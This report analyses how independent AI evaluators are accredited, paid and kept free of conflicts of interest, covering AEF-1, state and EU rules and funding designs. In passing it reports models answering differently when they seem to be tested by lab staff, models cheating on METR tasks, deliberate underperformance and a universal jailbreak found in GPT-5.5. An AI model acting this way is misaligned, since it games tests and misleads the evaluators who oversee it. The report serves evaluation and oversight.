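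AI models can respond differently depending on who appears to be testing them, a difficulty that other products rarely present. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI lab employees. Two competent evaluators could therefore get different results from the same model.

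AI evaluators also have no good equivalent of reference materials, the samples with known properties that testing laboratories use to check their instruments. A model with a planted fault is a partial substitute, but nobody has a model whose tendency to deceive people is known in advance. Britain's national measurement institute may help, as Horton (2026) reported in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* that the government had given it £10.5 million for a centre to develop practical tools for identifying and assessing AI risks.

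A certification body also needs an agreed limit to compare results with. Without one, an accredited evaluator could measure a model accurately but have no basis for saying it had passed. AI labs mostly set the limits for dangerous capabilities themselves.

### The first accreditation schemes

Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist. That is true of frontier testing, but not of all AI testing. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported on 14 October that Singapore had announced a scheme to accredit AI testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the scheme, has since named a first group of firms.

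AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a scheme for accrediting firms that test applications built with generative AI, such as a bank's customer-service assistant. The criteria are technical ability, good standing, finances, operations and business scope. None of them deals with impartiality, so a firm could apparently qualify while selling safeguards to the companies it tests, although the foundation may ask about this in practice. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers, so it promotes the firms it is supposed to judge. It acknowledges that its approval doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe and doesn't cover changes made after the test.

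Accreditation may be weak evidence of independence, as an American case shows. In June 2026 the accreditation body ANAB accredited an inspection laboratory owned by the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026). The laboratory inspects robots and other physical systems that companies develop with NVIDIA's own safety products. ANAB used a different standard, ISO/IEC 17020, which covers inspection. NVIDIA's inspectors may well be competent and fair, but NVIDIA sells more of its products if the systems pass.

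Several similar announcements have little to do with testing models. According to UKAS, the British certification company BSI can now certify organisations to another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for managing their AI responsibly. A company could hold that certificate even if no one had tested its models for dangerous capabilities. In Poland, a facility with "AI" in its name gained accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 in June, but NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) shows that the accreditation covers the security of internet-connected consumer devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* describes a scheme for security testers who use AI in their work, whatever they are testing.

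### Would accreditation come too early?

Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up a tiered accreditation programme for auditors, overseen by a separate body. Accreditation could lock in weak methods. If an accreditation body had approved a list of tests in 2024, the leading models would now pass many of them easily, and evaluators might still be running them to keep their status. Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluation could shrink to a checklist. They also point out that a competent evaluator can correctly apply a method that can't support the conclusion.

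This argument is strong against a fixed list of approved tests but weaker against accreditation itself. Under ISO/IEC 17025, testing laboratories mostly choose their own methods but must show that those methods work. An accreditation body could begin with simple question-and-answer tests, which are feasible to validate, and leave out red teaming until someone can define a valid result. Singapore's accreditations last only 12 months, so the foundation has a regular chance to update its criteria.

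The other worry is that accreditation would shut out small evaluators. If the paperwork occupied one person half-time, it would take up less than 2% of METR's staff time but about 17% of a three-person team's. The rules can reduce this burden. Singapore charges no fees. Kalkar and colleagues would accept detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations from a small evaluator in place of a compliance department. They would also let specialists work under a larger organisation that took responsibility for the result.

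Access to models could be a bigger obstacle to accreditation than paperwork. If AI evaluators had to complete a commercial evaluation every year, as Common Criteria testing laboratories do in the United States, an evaluator could lose its accreditation because AI labs stopped inviting it to test their models. This would give the labs even more power over their evaluators. Proficiency tests on open-weight models would avoid this problem, because evaluators could prove their competence without any AI lab's help.

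Accreditation would also leave labs free to pick the most lenient evaluator on the list, as Gujarat's plants could with their certified auditors.

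## What do the written rules on evaluator independence cover, and what do they miss?

No accreditation body sets conditions for frontier evaluators, so most rules on their independence come from voluntary documents. Evaluators, labs and governments have each written some. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, deals most directly with independence.

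### What AEF-1 requires

The forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Adan and colleagues credit the text to Stosz and colleagues, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) adds that METR staff contributed. Evaluators therefore helped write the rules for their own work. AEF-1 is voluntary, and the forum has no power over labs or evaluators.

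The standard applies to one evaluation at a time. Part of it concerns working conditions. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs enough time for a thorough assessment, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The evaluator also needs to be able to put open-ended queries to the model and, ideally, to see its internals.

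The minimum requirement for access is low, because a researcher with an ordinary account can already send open-ended queries. An evaluation could therefore meet the requirement and still be too shallow to support the conclusion a lab wants to draw.

Two clauses deal with independence itself. Under Section 2.2, the system provider (the company whose model is being tested) must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have clearly disclosed any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and the checklist turns this into specific questions. One item requires disclosure if a competitor of the system provider owns a stake in the evaluator. Another covers whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

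Control by the lab violates the standard, but an evaluator with a conflict of interest can satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing it. Some medical bodies require more than disclosure. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write clinical guidelines, a panel member with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

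METR has published its answers to the checklist with its reports, so outsiders who have never seen the contract can compare the answers with other public information.

### What labs and governments have written

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report describes what its member labs do or have considered doing, and doesn't prescribe standards. It lists "independence of judgment" among the marks of a good assessment but has no rule on who pays, which conflicts matter or whether a lab may edit a draft. It leaves funding models and procedures for sharing findings to future work. It is much firmer about security. Assessors must follow strict data-handling rules and show that they can be trusted with privileged access before they get it.

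The report would also let a lab's own employees do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that run its internal tests. But such employees couldn't meet section 2.2 of AEF-1, because they work for the lab.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mostly about whether a result means what it appears to mean. It advises evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models. It also advises them to look for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance. The advice is good, and such errors can be large. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating.

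The playbook doesn't cover payment, conflicts of interest or the review of drafts. In it, OpenAI does ask evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's reason is that customers are likely to use the models this way and that a cruder harness could make a model look less capable than it is. The reason is fair, and evaluators can also use other harnesses, but the request makes the lab's software a standard part of the outside test.

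OpenAI's September 2026 principles come closer to addressing independence. Constantin reported that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, wrote that assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Labs could request redactions, a weaker right than OpenAI's right to approve METR's post in June.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guide to automated tests specifically for third-party evaluators, but the guide doesn't cover how to interpret the results. It also has no rules on payment, conflicts or a lab's review of drafts. Some of its technical advice still protects independence. It treats preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators agree on their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start setting up the model. An evaluator that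 has committed to a scoring method can't later switch to one the lab prefers without leaving a trace.

The guide also suggests checking early results against the lab's own published scores, or other published evaluations, and investigating large differences. This helps evaluators catch a faulty copy of the model, but it could also work in the lab's favour. If evaluators look for errors only when their results disagree with the lab's, they will miss errors that happen to produce agreement. Also checking a random sample of the results that agree would reduce this problem.

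| | Payment | Conflicts of interest | Lab's review of drafts | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 (evaluators) | Lab must have no financial control over the evaluator | Evaluator discloses them | Evaluator controls how it presents results | Methods should be transparent |
| Frontier Model Forum (labs) | No rule; wants "sustainable funding models" | Independent judgement, but no rule on conflicts | No rule | Procedures still to come; must protect proprietary information |
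| OpenAI (a lab) | Separate 2025 promise that no payment depends on results | No rule in the playbook | Time to fix findings; lab may request redactions | Playbook lists what a report should contain, subject to security and confidentiality |
| Government network | No rule | No rule | No rule | Advice on recording and reporting results, but no right to publish |

The differences mostly fit the positions of the groups that wrote the documents. Labs have secrets to protect, and their documents are most specific about security and technical mistakes that evaluators might make. Evaluators worry about interference from labs, and AEF-1 is strictest on that point. The government institutes needed agreement among ten members, several of which rely on labs' cooperation for their own tests, so a technical guide was probably the easiest option.

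Rules on all these subjects can be brief and simple. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and safeguards*, which governs the school's assessments of AI systems, covers most of them in a short list. Fees don't depend on favourable findings. The people who control an assessment should disclose relevant financial ties. The assessors fix their scenarios and scoring criteria before reviewing any of the system's outputs. The applicant may correct facts but doesn't control ratings or conclusions.

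### Evaluators' own policies

Some evaluators have stricter rules of their own. METR's rule is the reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman borrowed to judge the forum's members. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* limits funding from all for-profit AI developers combined, including any charities acting for them, to 10% of its annual revenue, so it could withstand losing any one of them as a funder.

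FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish what it learns, apart from confidential information, and reports that it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its rights. It may hold back a finding to prevent clear harm, for example until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competitive damage. Anthropic used a broader exception in November, when it redacted METR's evidence because the information could help other developers.

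A numerical limit is easy to check but covers only money. METR's test can catch conflicts that nobody thought to list, such as a friendship or a hoped-for job. But METR has to guess what a reasonable outsider would think, and it has a stake in the answer.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

After Bak-Coleman questioned the independence of the forum's members in November, some people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1 in response. Bak-Coleman's critique of AEF-1, published on 3 December 2026, begins with an invented case. An evaluator assesses a company that his sister runs, and a rich relative has funded both organisations. During the assessment she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that a harsh report would lose him the job and any future invitation. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

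**Past and future jobs.** The wording supports Bak-Coleman's first criticism. A question about people who "simultaneously work for" a lab doesn't cover someone who left last month, finished a consulting contract or has a job offer there.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

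METR's "No" was accurate, and Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures in the same report. The general rule in section 2.4 of AEF-1 covers potential conflicts, which should include a possible job, so the standard doesn't permit an evaluator to hide one. The fault is in the checklist, because METR's accurate answer would have misled someone who read only the answers. A less open evaluator could have answered "No" without disclosing the talks at all.

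The job talks probably mattered by METR's test, because the team was small enough that one person could have had considerable influence on the assessment. There is no evidence that this evaluator, or either of the others, softened a finding.

Scientific and medical bodies usually check for competing interests over a fixed past period. The journal PNAS counts those from the 48 months before submission. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Identification mitigation and disclosure toolkit* uses 24 months for people who control the content of medical education, and counts financial ties of any size. A similar period would suit former employees and consultants, but it wouldn't cover the METR case, which would need a separate question about job offers and negotiations.

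**Competitors.** Bak-Coleman is right that Section 2.2 doesn't bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, since it names only the system provider. OpenAI could control an evaluator and have it assess Anthropic without breaking that clause. The evaluator would only have to disclose any stake OpenAI held in it. Disclosure seems too weak a safeguard when a competitor controls the evaluator, because the competitor could gain from a damaging report and might also learn the assessed lab's secrets.

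The AI Evaluator Forum already wrote a better rule in its September letter on embedding, where it asked that "frontier AI companies" in general, not only the one under assessment, neither own nor govern an embedded evaluator. Using the same words in section 2.2 would close the gap.

Bak-Coleman also considers AEF-1 too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues. American audit rules are stricter. *ET Section 100*, a rule of the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of public companies, treats an audit firm's independence as impaired if someone on the audit team has a close relative in a key position at the client. The same applies if the team member knows the relative has a financial interest in the client that is large by the relative's own standards. A rule like this would exclude the brother in Bak-Coleman's story whatever he disclosed.

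**Future access.** The most serious criticism, and the hardest to fix by redrafting, is that AEF-1 can't stop a lab from using future access to pressure an evaluator. Each checklist covers a single evaluation, while the pressure comes from the prospect of the next one. Adan and colleagues describe the same limit in milder terms. AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access, and they think one should first ask whether the evaluator could keep testing new models, and attack them hard, without putting that access at risk.

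In its pilot with four labs, METR left out some unflattering claims and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though regulators and customers might have found a comparison very useful. METR stands by its conclusions. It chose this restraint itself, so a rule guaranteeing evaluators control over presentation wouldn't have prevented it.

Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1's length is less convincing, because much of the document is about access, resources and methods. It is about 19 pages long, compared with roughly one page for the conflict-of-interest policy of the main committee of medical journal editors. The criticism of its references is fairer. Nearly all 39 concern AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work, although medicine and finance have studied conflicts of interest for decades.

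The forum had apparently not replied publicly by 5 December, two days after the critique appeared.

### Strict rules in a small field

The best argument for lenient rules is that few people are qualified to evaluate models, and many of them have worked for a lab. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that there were still few experts with both knowledge of a field and skill in drawing out a model's abilities.

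How much a strict rule would shrink the pool of evaluators depends on how widely it applies. Suppose 100 people are qualified to lead a certain kind of assessment, and 60 of them worked for one of five labs in the past four years, 12 at each. A rule against assessing a former employer would leave 88 people available for any given lab. Extending the rule to the former employer's competitors would leave only 40. Shortening the period from four years to two would raise that number to about 70, if people left the labs at a steady rate.

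The scarcity of evaluators is therefore a good argument against a broad ban, but it hardly applies to disclosure. The forum could add questions about the past four years and about job talks without losing any evaluators. Barring people from assessing a company they are negotiating with would also do little to reduce the supply, since the bar would end with the negotiations.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests changing evaluators between engagements so that they don't grow too close to the lab. This would be difficult with only two or three organisations able to do the work, because the same one would soon be back. Each newcomer would also spend part of its limited time learning how the lab's systems work.

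## What do governments require, and who else could pay for testing?

AEF-1 is voluntary. A law can make outside audits compulsory, but so far lawmakers have mostly let companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that the audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028. California and New York have similar transparency laws but don't require audits.

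The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers of very large models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, then hire an auditor every year to check that it has complied. The auditor doesn't have to test any models. Because each developer sets the danger thresholds in its own framework, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a developer whose thresholds were far too lenient.

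The lab chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". If the phrase means only ownership, a firm could earn most of its income from consulting for a lab and still audit it. Like section 2.2 of AEF-1, the rule also doesn't cover an auditor's financial ties to the lab's competitors. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic but could audit OpenAI.

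The rules on access are much stronger. The lab must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the lab has published, though it may insist that the auditor read the material on site and take no copies. The report must describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff.

The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it sends the same redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and material that could harm security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. OpenAI has promised more than these rules require in its pilot with Transluce, where a committee of its foundation's board will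 see the unredacted findings.

A lab that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs less than the first penalty, but that a deeper one could cost more.

The Act also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues. Outside auditors are not among those recipients, so an employee who took a concern straight to the auditor might have to rely on Illinois's general whistleblower law.

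### The European Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires tests of the models themselves. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them whether or not they sign.

Besides running their own tests, signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model. A lab can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the lab searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 working days is one acceptable way to search. Because so few organisations can do this work, labs may be able to use the second exception quite often.

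The lab chooses the evaluator and would normally pay it. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the lab financially, operationally or for management, and whose conclusions the lab doesn't control. This is stricter than the Illinois rule, although it isn't obvious when an evaluator that charges labs becomes financially dependent on one. The lab sends any available evaluator reports to the EU's AI Office with its own report on the model, subject to confidentiality. The Code also requires labs to get the evaluator's permission before storing or analysing its exchanges with the model. That would keep private test questions and undisclosed attacks out of a lab's logs if the lab complies.

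### California's voluntary scheme

California's governor signed two laws on auditors in September 2026. The first creates an official status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Nobody has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

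The definition of independence is close to the European one, but leaves out financial dependence. An organisation may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each year it reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to send them its findings about any particular company. The agency must also set up working groups to advise on standards. These must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the labs will help to shape the rules for their own auditors.

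A lab might still volunteer for an audit because, if it is sued over harm from its model, a court may treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This also gives labs a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

The second law requires people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law to register by 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek or negotiate a job with the audited company during the audit. If this rule had covered METR's November assessment of Anthropic, it would have excluded the evaluator who was in job talks with the company. Legislators removed limits from an earlier version of the bill that also barred auditors from working for the audited company in the year before and the year after an audit.

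California may go further. Its governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and set a standard for an adequate audit (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

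*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the Accord's main promises. Each company will adopt "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump on the companies: "They're going to be policing each other." The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the steps should later become law.

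*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If they keep to that order, they will choose their auditors before settling the standards to audit against.

Some of these auditors may come from outside the small field of AI safety. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture on an evaluation practice. Accenture has far more staff than METR or Apollo Research and long experience with confidential material. But it also sells its clients help with using Anthropic's models, and the September open letter on embedding would rule out an evaluator that has significant other business with the lab.

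| | Does the lab have to do it? | Who chooses and pays | What counts as independent | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | The lab | No financial interest either way; fee doesn't depend on results | The lab; the state and public get a redacted copy |
| EU Code | Yes, if it has signed, with two exceptions | The lab | No financial, operational or management dependence | The lab and, subject to confidentiality, the AI Office |
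| California (SB 813) | No | The company that wants the assessment | No operational or management dependence; market-rate fees allowed | The company; the state gets reports on methods and funding |
| White House Accord | Promised, but not legally required | The lab | An "independent external auditor" | A committee of the lab's board |

### Government institutes as evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation need a lab's consent, though not its money. In 2026 the American centre made new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios reported that its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes all of this testing as voluntary. Neither institute has the legal power to demand an unreleased model, so Anthropic could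 decline the British review in September.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, appoint outside experts to test it, and fine a developer that refuses access. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute has more experience of testing but lacks these legal powers.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the limits of voluntary testing. The British institute judged it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. In six hours of expert work, the institute also found a universal jailbreak, which works for a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute couldn't properly test the final version, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

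Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked, and that such testing achieves little if the government can't verify the final product and the company can ignore the result. Both points are fair, but they need different remedies. A right of access would have let the institute insist on a retest, but only a power to delay the release would have made OpenAI wait for the result. The institute's work was still useful because OpenAI learned of a serious weakness before customers could exploit it. Transformer also accepts that the fix may have worked and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts.

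Governments can also pressure their own evaluators. Transformer relays a report that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the American centre, then reversed the decision while Burns was starting the job. The reason isn't public. OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated their agreements with the centre to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, so a change of president could change what the centre tests for.

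The White House has kept secret its framework for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details, and that taking part was voluntary. The good reasons for hiding some test questions don't apply to the rules on which models qualify or what happens to a model that does badly. Without seeing those rules, the public can't tell whether the government treats a favoured company more gently.

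Funding also limits testing. Britain gave the institute's forerunner £100 million in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in the 2024 budget year. Those figures are old, but they show how much government funding can differ when no rule ties the budget to the amount of work.

### What a levy would raise

A levy would link the two by making the companies that create the work pay for it. Illinois already has a small one. Under the Senate's version of the bill, each large developer pays a share of the state's cost of running the law, but not the cost of the audits.

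Suppose the levy were 0.05% of annual revenue. A company at the Illinois threshold would pay

0.0005 × $500 million = $250,000.

A fee of 0.05% of revenue would raise $250,000 from a lab with revenue of $500 million. That wouldn't cover even one basic audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The rate would have to be 0.06% to 0.12% to cover a basic audit, and at least 0.2% to cover a deeper one costing $1 million. For a lab with revenue of $20 billion, the 0.05% rate would raise $10 million, as much as Congress set aside for the entire US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

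What counts as revenue matters even more than the rate. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A levy of 0.05% on all of it would raise $175 million, and Alphabet would pay about 95% of any fund it shared with the $20 billion lab. A fund that dependent on one company would be vulnerable to that company's lobbying. Charging only for AI revenue would be fairer, but companies could argue for years about which revenue that is. Kalkar and colleagues avoid the problem by basing fees mainly on the expected work, including the assessment's complexity and the access it needs, with a sliding scale for company size.

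### Paying without choosing

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues published a design for independent verification organisations in which the companies pay but have no control over the work. It goes well beyond California's scheme of the same name. For a frontier lab, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Legislators decide which systems need an outside evaluation. The evaluators don't decide this themselves.
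2. The lab pays a compulsory fee into a common fund in advance.
3. An oversight body decides which organisations are qualified, and for what kind of work. A separately governed administrator runs the fund.
4. Qualified evaluators bid for the job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the access they need. A committee first rejects any bid that isn't technically adequate, and only then compares costs.
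5. The lab can object to the chosen evaluator if it has evidence of a conflict or a missing qualification. It can't pick a replacement.
6. If the lab withholds information, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. An evaluator that still can't see enough may report that the evidence is insufficient, so the lab can't pass by hiding things.
7. The administrator pays the evaluator as it completes agreed stages of the work. Finding more faults doesn't earn it more, and neither does finding fewer.
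8. The lab and the oversight body receive the full report, and the public gets a statement of the result and its limits. If the lab disputes a finding, a second evaluator reviews it, and a protected reserve in the fund covers the cost.

This would remove the lab's power to reward an evaluator with another contract, which a flat fee or a donor's money can't do alone. It has most of the features that worked in Gujarat. The arbitrator matters just as much, because a lab could still deny access to an evaluator whose pay is guaranteed.

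The design needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator and organisations to certify staff and validate methods. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these don't exist or have no mandate for this work. The field is so small that these bodies would have to recruit from the evaluators they were meant to supervise. Paying evaluators by agreed stages could also discourage them from investigating unexpected results. For example, METR didn't plan its test of GPT-5.6 Sol around cheating, but the cheating became its most important finding. The design does let evaluators change their plans if they document why, which should help if the administrator readily accepts such changes.

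Control would move from the labs to the people who appoint the administrator. A public body would approve the fund's budget, so a government that disliked the findings could cut its funding. Fees fixed by law for several years would make this harder.

Congress has considered two proposals to license verification organisations. A draft called the Great American AI Act would have the American centre issue the licences, while the FRONTIER AI Act would give that job to the Commerce Department. Both propose assessments every six months. According to DLA Piper, the first would let developers hire their own auditors, so a lab could still pick the most lenient licensed firm. That draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the main penalties for careless work.

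A simpler change would be to let the regulator choose the auditor and bill the lab. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can do this when it wants an expert review of a financial firm. Illinois could adopt the same rule without creating a fund or several new institutions, although it would need officials who can tell good evaluators from bad ones.

### Who would inspect the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit oversight board. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Until it exists, they want labs, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public analyses of how good the audits are.

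Public companies must pay fees to support the PCAOB, but those fees pay for its inspectors, not the audits, and each company still hires its own auditor. The fees are therefore not a model for a levy on testing. A similar body for AI would make lenient work riskier for auditors, but they would still want repeat business, so the body would work better alongside a rule on who chooses the auditor.

Kalkar and colleagues want the inspectors to review the most important assessments, any that prompt credible complaints, and some chosen at random. The inspected firm mustn't know in advance which assessments will be reviewed. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The leaks involved people who had left the PCAOB for KPMG and a PCAOB employee who hoped to do the same.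 Such moves would be hard to avoid in a field as small as AI evaluation.

An inspector also needs political protection. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to another regulator. That provision didn't become law, but it shows that even an established inspector with its own income can be at risk of abolition.

### Insurers and customers

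Insurers have good reason to want accurate tests, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require labs that sell to the state to have explicit cover. An insurer could then demand an audit before offering a policy.

Insurance should encourage testing for common losses more than testing for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and the lab's policy pays out at most $100 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $100,000. Even if an audit removed the risk completely, the insurer would lose money by paying $300,000 for it. The insurer could make the lab pay for the audit, but might then lose the lab to a less demanding competitor.

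Funding testing through insurance wouldn't avoid the small circle of evaluators either. Bak-Coleman mentioned Rajiv Dattani as a METR board member, and Brundage's paper lists him as a co-author employed by the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up.

Business customers could refuse to buy a model without an independent audit. The largest buyers, including governments, have the most leverage, and Brundage and colleagues propose writing audit requirements into public contracts. But most customers want to know whether a model works in their own business. Kalkar and colleagues rightly want more such testing, but a bank has little reason to pay for a study of how a lab uses its unreleased models internally.

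Each customer would also prefer that somebody else paid. Esposito and Zhang describe the general form of this problem for test makers. If *V* is the value of a good test to society and *C* is the cost of making it, the best level of spending for society maximises *V* − *C*. A private test maker that captures only a share α of the value instead maximises α*V* − *C*, so it spends too little.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose spending $*I* million on a test produces benefits worth $4√*I* million. Net benefit is highest at $4 million of spending. A company that captures half the benefit would spend only $1 million, a quarter as much. A single customer usually captures far less than half.

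### Public money and trusts

The best argument for direct public funding is that a government can pay for tests that benefit everyone, and the evaluator doesn't have to please a lab or find a buyer. But taxpayers bear the cost, and the budget depends on politics. Public salaries may also be too low to compete with the labs, a concern Kalkar and colleagues raise about a government-run oversight body.

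A lab could also set aside money for evaluators in advance and give up control of it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, and it can't end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. But the board still relies on Meta for new money, so it comes under more pressure to please Meta as the fund runs down. A trust for AI evaluators would have the same weakness unless several labs paid in and the law required them to continue.

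| Who pays | Capture | Money | Expertise | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab hires its own evaluator | High; it can hire someone else next time | Ample | Good, because the evaluator learns the lab's systems | Low |
| Levy with a separate administrator | Lower for each test; labs can still lobby over fees | Ample if the rate is high enough | Depends on who chooses the evaluators | Moderate; officials approve the budget |
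| Insurers | Moderate; they compete for the labs' business | Limited by the size of the policy | Good on common losses, weak on new risks | Low |
| Business customers | Low for large buyers | Small, because each prefers others to pay | Good on their own uses | Low, except for government buyers |
| Direct public funding | Low from payment, but labs may still control access | Varies with the budget | Strong in security; pay may limit hiring | High |

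Every payer has weaknesses, so it would make sense to combine them. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the American government and carmakers, and committees independent of its sponsors review its projects. A similar fund for AI evaluation could survive if either the government or the industry turned against it, though perhaps not if both did at once.

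### Who should write which tests

Who should pay may also depend on the test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes four arrangements: a government can develop a test itself, work with a contractor, or give an outside organisation a grant, or the AI company can develop it. The paper proposes nine criteria for choosing among these, applied in two steps to find developers that are both capable and suitable. Its main concerns include conflicts of interest, skills and access to information.

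Asking about capability as well as suitability prevents choosing a test writer that lacks the necessary knowledge or has a conflict of interest. A university may be independent but lack the secret information needed to write a test about nuclear weapons, so a government would be the better choice. A lab may know more than anyone about how its monitoring works, but it has an interest in an easy test, so an outside organisation with a grant and good access would be more suitable.

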